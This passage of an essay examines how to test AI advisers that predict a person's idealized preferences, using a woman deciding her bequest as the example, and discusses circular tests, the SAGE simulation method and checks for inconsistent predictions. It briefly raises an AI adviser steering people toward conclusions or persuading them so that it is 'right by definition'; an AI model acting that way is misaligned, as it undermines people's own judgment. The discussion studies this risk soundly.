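The timing of the choice matters too. If Ana can reject a procedure after seeing its recommendation, she may keep only procedures that agree with her, but if she can't, she has to accept a result that might be good evidence that she chose badly. A reasonable compromise is to have her choose and record her reasons before she sees any recommendation, then let her change her mind and record those reasons too. Suppose she chose impartiality, learned that it favored giving away half her estate, and then rejected it,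 saying she had forgotten her promise to her son. We would learn more about her from that rejection than from either the choice or the recommendation alone.

Carlsmith ends up close to this view. He suggests treating our various idealized selves as candidate advisers and accepting that it is up to us which to listen to. The adviser's prediction would then be a fact for Ana to consider, with no special authority over her.

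*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) goes further and drops the goal of predicting the right answer. According to the paper, the main danger with questions that have no ground truth is that a model will steer people toward a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. In simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the model picks a reference population suited to the question, though the user may be able to change the population. The model asks simulations of individuals from that population for their judgments, summarizes the answers, and shows the user whom it consulted and how representative the summary is.

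For Ana, the model might simulate 200 parents of disabled adults and report that most would provide for the child first, and why the others wouldn't. Researchers could check this summary by asking real parents, but they couldn't check a claim about an idealized Ana that way. The summary would need checking because simulated people have often turned out to be too similar to each other.

Some circularity remains. Parents of disabled adults, regular donors to charity and retired nurses would probably give different answers, and deciding which group to consult is a little like choosing an idealization procedure, except that Ana can see the choice and try another group. A drawback is that even an accurate survey of other people doesn't show what *she* would want on reflection. The claim that SAGE protects her ability to decide for herself would need a separate test.

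### Harmful circles and ordinary ones

All measurement relies on some theory. A nurse who reads a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands steadily as it warms, and this assumption doesn't make the reading circular. Relying on a theory is harmful when the theory guarantees that the prediction will pass the test.

Suppose the adviser predicts that accurate facts will raise the average bequest by 12 percentage points, and researchers assume that accurate facts move people toward their idealized preferences. If bequests fall by 6 points instead, the prediction has failed even under that assumption. But if the researchers then exclude everyone who became less generous, on the grounds that their reflection must have gone wrong, no decline in generosity can count against the prediction. A similar problem arises if a developer defines Ana's idealized preference as whatever she endorses after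 talking to the adviser, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser would then be right by definition.

Even a test that can fail doesn't prove its assumption about value. Other instruments and later physics supported the belief that mercury expands steadily, but another experiment of the same kind can't support the belief that informed preferences are a better guide to Ana's good than her present ones. That belief needs an argument, such as Sobel's, and people who reject the argument can accept every number in the experiment without changing their minds about what is good for her.

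Some evidence against an adviser doesn't depend on the choice of theory. If the adviser puts a 70% probability on an idealized Ana leaving at least a third to charity, and a 60% probability on the same Ana leaving at least a quarter, at least one of the figures is wrong. If the law where Ana lives reserves three-quarters of an estate for the children, she can't follow advice to leave a third to charity. If the recommendation changes with the color of her house, no serious theory could justify the change. And if all twelve figures in the table had stayed at 5%, supporters of all three theories would have had reason to doubt the prediction that an idealized Ana would leave a third.

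Errors about Ana's present life count too, although they refute the adviser's reasons more directly than its conclusion. If the adviser recommended a third on the assumption that the state would pay for her daughter's care, and the state won't, the recommendation has lost its support, though a third could still be the right answer by luck.

An adviser is easier to refute if it predicts how a person's preferences will change at intermediate steps. Suppose it predicts that Ana will favor giving 10% after a month of reading, 20% after six months, and one third with unlimited time. If she reads for six months and still wants to leave everything to her children, its account of how she changes is wrong, whether or not reading is the right way to idealize her.
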